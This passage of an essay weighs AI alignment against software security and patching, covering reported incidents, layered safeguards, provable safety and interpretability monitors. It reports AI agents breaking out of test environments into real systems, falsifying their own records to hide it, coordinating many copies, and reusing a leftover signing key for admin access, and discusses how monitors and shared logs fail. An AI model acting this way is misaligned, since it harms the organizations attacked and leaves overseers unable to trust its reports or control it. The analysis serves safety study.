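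Language models have weakened this argument because they learn much about human values from ordinary text. A user can tell one to be polite without defining politeness. Several essays discussed in *IABIED Book Review* cite this as a sign that alignment is easier than Yudkowsky thought.

But understanding a rule doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. METR found that the agents knew hacking Hugging Face was outside their task. Some expressed ethical hesitation, but this very rarely limited what they did. According to Alexander, at least one of the two models involved had definitely gone through alignment training, and METR understood that the other wasn't a version with its safeguards left out.

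Training examples can also fit more than one goal. In 2022, researchers trained an AI to collect a coin in the video game CoinRun, always placing the coin at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the AI still ran to the end and mostly missed it. Putting the coin in random places during training helps, so the failure is easy to repair once noticed. But nobody can vary every detail in advance, and a model doing tasks on the internet encounters many more details than one playing a video game.

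Some rules for AI are precise enough for ordinary software to enforce. For example, a test environment can block every connection except those on a short list, whatever the model has learned. A rule like "Don't mislead the customer" is too vague for that, so developers have to rely on training and on people who check the results.

### Break-ins that nobody noticed

When a photo viewer crashes, its maker can see that something is wrong, but AI agents can fail without any such sign. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on July 21, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found that three of its models had broken into the real systems of three organizations, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The models were supposed to be doing a "capture-the-flag" exercise, in which they look for hidden information on a practice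 machine.

The earliest of these break-ins happened in April, and The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic is second major AI company to reveal its systems hacked* (2026) reports that they had gone undetected. If each took a single run, a reviewer who read 1,000 randomly chosen runs would have had about a 2% chance of seeing any of them. Anthropic encouraged other companies to search their records too.

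OpenAI's agents were harder to check because some of them altered the evidence. METR found 96 with falsified records, and there could have been more. Software defenders also miss attacks, but a buffer overflow doesn't alter the log that would reveal it unless an attacker uses it to do so.

Late discovery was tolerable in these cases because the damage was limited, and software security has depended on that. After WannaCry disrupted hospitals, people installed the patch. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), argue that humans would get no second attempt at aligning an AI far more capable than they are. They compare alignment to computer security because both involve intelligent opponents, but they also compare it to launching a space probe, which engineers usually can't repair afterward.

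The two comparisons don't support the same conclusion. Software is the standard example of a product people can repair after release, so Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that there will be only one try must rest on their beliefs about AI. Fifty years of patching neither confirm nor refute it. Some critics call their argument unfalsifiable and would rather study problems that appear in existing systems.

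Those problems are now serious enough to give both sides something to study. One of the people who investigated the July attack wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that it was a major warning shot and might be the last. Ajeya Cotra of METR judged the attack more than halfway to a full AI takeover. That is a personal impression, and nobody has a scale for measuring how close an attack comes to a takeover. Still, a plan to learn from each failure works only if the failures get worse gradually and people notice the mild ones.

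### New models and old copies

*Patch resistant* warns that a fix that works at one level of ability will probably break at the next. Alexander makes the same point with a story in which slow-witted demons enslave Decker in Hell. They beat him whenever he disobeys, and he soon behaves. The demons conclude that they can safely make a million copies of him with superhuman strength, but Decker has learned only to obey those who can punish him.

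Software developers add new flaws with each feature, but AI companies replace the whole model every few months. A new release could in principle bring back every old problem, though this mostly hasn't happened with known attacks. In tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, newer models resisted nearly all the prompt injections that had often worked against GPT-4.1. AI companies can reuse the data and methods that fixed the previous model, and Anthropic's results suggest that some methods also work on larger models.

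The new failures came with new abilities. A model must be able to find an unknown vulnerability before it can use one to leave its test environment, and it must be able to organize 1,200 copies of itself before it can use them to attack another company. Benchmarks of old failures would not have revealed either problem. The pattern resembles that of OpenBSD and Firefox, where old code got safer while new code kept adding flaws, though AI has a much shorter record.

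Failures can also outlast the model that caused them. Axios reports that another internal OpenAI model found a signing key that earlier agents had left behind and used it to create an administrator account. Retraining the earlier agents wouldn't have removed the key.

Fixes can reach users of a hosted model faster than almost any software patch. The company replaces the model on its own servers, and everyone gets the new version the next time they use it. Customers such as hospitals don't have to find out which of their machines still run the old one. But safeguards added just before release come too late for a model that causes trouble during testing. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* identifies the model mainly responsible for the July incident as an internal prototype that was never meant for release.

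For downloaded models, the patch gap may never close. Z.ai can publish a safer version of GLM, but it can't take back the copies of GLM 5.3 that people already have, and they can retrain those copies to remove safeguards. Most software users want patches installed, as the software company does, but someone who downloads a model to build exploits has good reason to refuse the update.

### Safeguards with a common weakness

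If no single safeguard is reliable, developers can combine several, as *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) recommends. The paper compares safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, whose holes rarely line up. Boaz Barak's *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* (2025) argues that detecting misbehavior is more important than preventing it.

Coral also wants backups, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks. But she wants one main defense that should work by itself, and she warns against stacking weak ones. She says that if an amateur encrypts a message with twenty homemade codes in a row, an intern at the National Security Agency will break them all in an afternoon.

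Nobody has a main defense of that quality for AI, which leaves developers with the weaker ones. Their value depends on whether they fail independently, and in July they didn't. Suppose each agent has only a 0.1% chance of finding a way out of its test environment. With 1,200 agents, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 70%

If agents share a message board, one that escapes can explain its method to all the others, whereas on separate machines there would be only one escape. The ability to falsify records is just as damaging, because the scoring program, the automatic monitors and the human investigators may all rely on the same record.

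This suggests keeping the logs on a machine that agents can't write to before adding more monitors that read them. The separate machine protects everything that depends on the logs, while a second monitor that reads the same falsified log adds almost nothing. A monitor built on the model it is watching also adds almost nothing if both have the same blind spots.

Axios reports that METR and Redwood Research staff, who spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack, think security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Cotra also told Axios that the agents kept coordinating after they had found the answers. Security controls limit how an agent can pursue its goal without changing the goal itself.

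### Can anyone build a safe AI by construction?

The most ambitious alternative to patching is to prove that an AI system is safe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) explains how this could work. A world model describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The proof could also set an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out completely.

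elspood was pessimistic about such proofs, partly because of the halting problem, a theorem that no program can decide for every other program whether it will ever stop. The theorem is less of an obstacle than elspood suggested. A checker doesn't have to judge every program. It can accept those that come with a valid proof and reject everything else, including some that are safe. seL4 passed exactly this kind of check.

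The world model is a much bigger obstacle. seL4's proof needed a model of a processor, and even that left out the timing differences that Meltdown exploited. A proof that an AI's business plan will hurt nobody would need a model of customers, competitors and everyone else the plan affects. Suppose a proof limits the chance of disaster to one in a million, but there is a 2% chance that the world model leaves out something that matters. The total risk could then be as high as about 2%, and proving a tighter limit would barely lower it.

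The verifier is the part that improved most in 2026, when AI models wrote millions of lines of proof about ordinary software. This progress helps secure the software around an AI. OpenAI's agents left their test environment through an unknown vulnerability, and a proof of the right property could have ruled out that kind of flaw. Designs such as CaMeL also limit what a model can do if it is fooled, and they don't require proving anything about the model. In both cases, people can write down what the software should prevent, but the AI still has to be able to do useful work within those limits.

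Proving something about the model itself would probably require a much better understanding of what its weights do. Interpretability researchers study this, and some hoped to explain a whole network. Anthropic's interpretability team moved away from that aim in 2026. Jack Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and that the team will concentrate on safety work that could prove useful within 18 months.

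The team has had more success with tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already uses such tools in monitors for its products, although Lindsey's team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. In software terms, the tools are a mitigation, because they may catch a model that is planning to cheat but don't make cheating impossible. These monitors at least don't depend on the record an agent writes about itself. Developers will have to be careful about training models against what the monitors detect, since that could reward models whose plans the monitors can't read.
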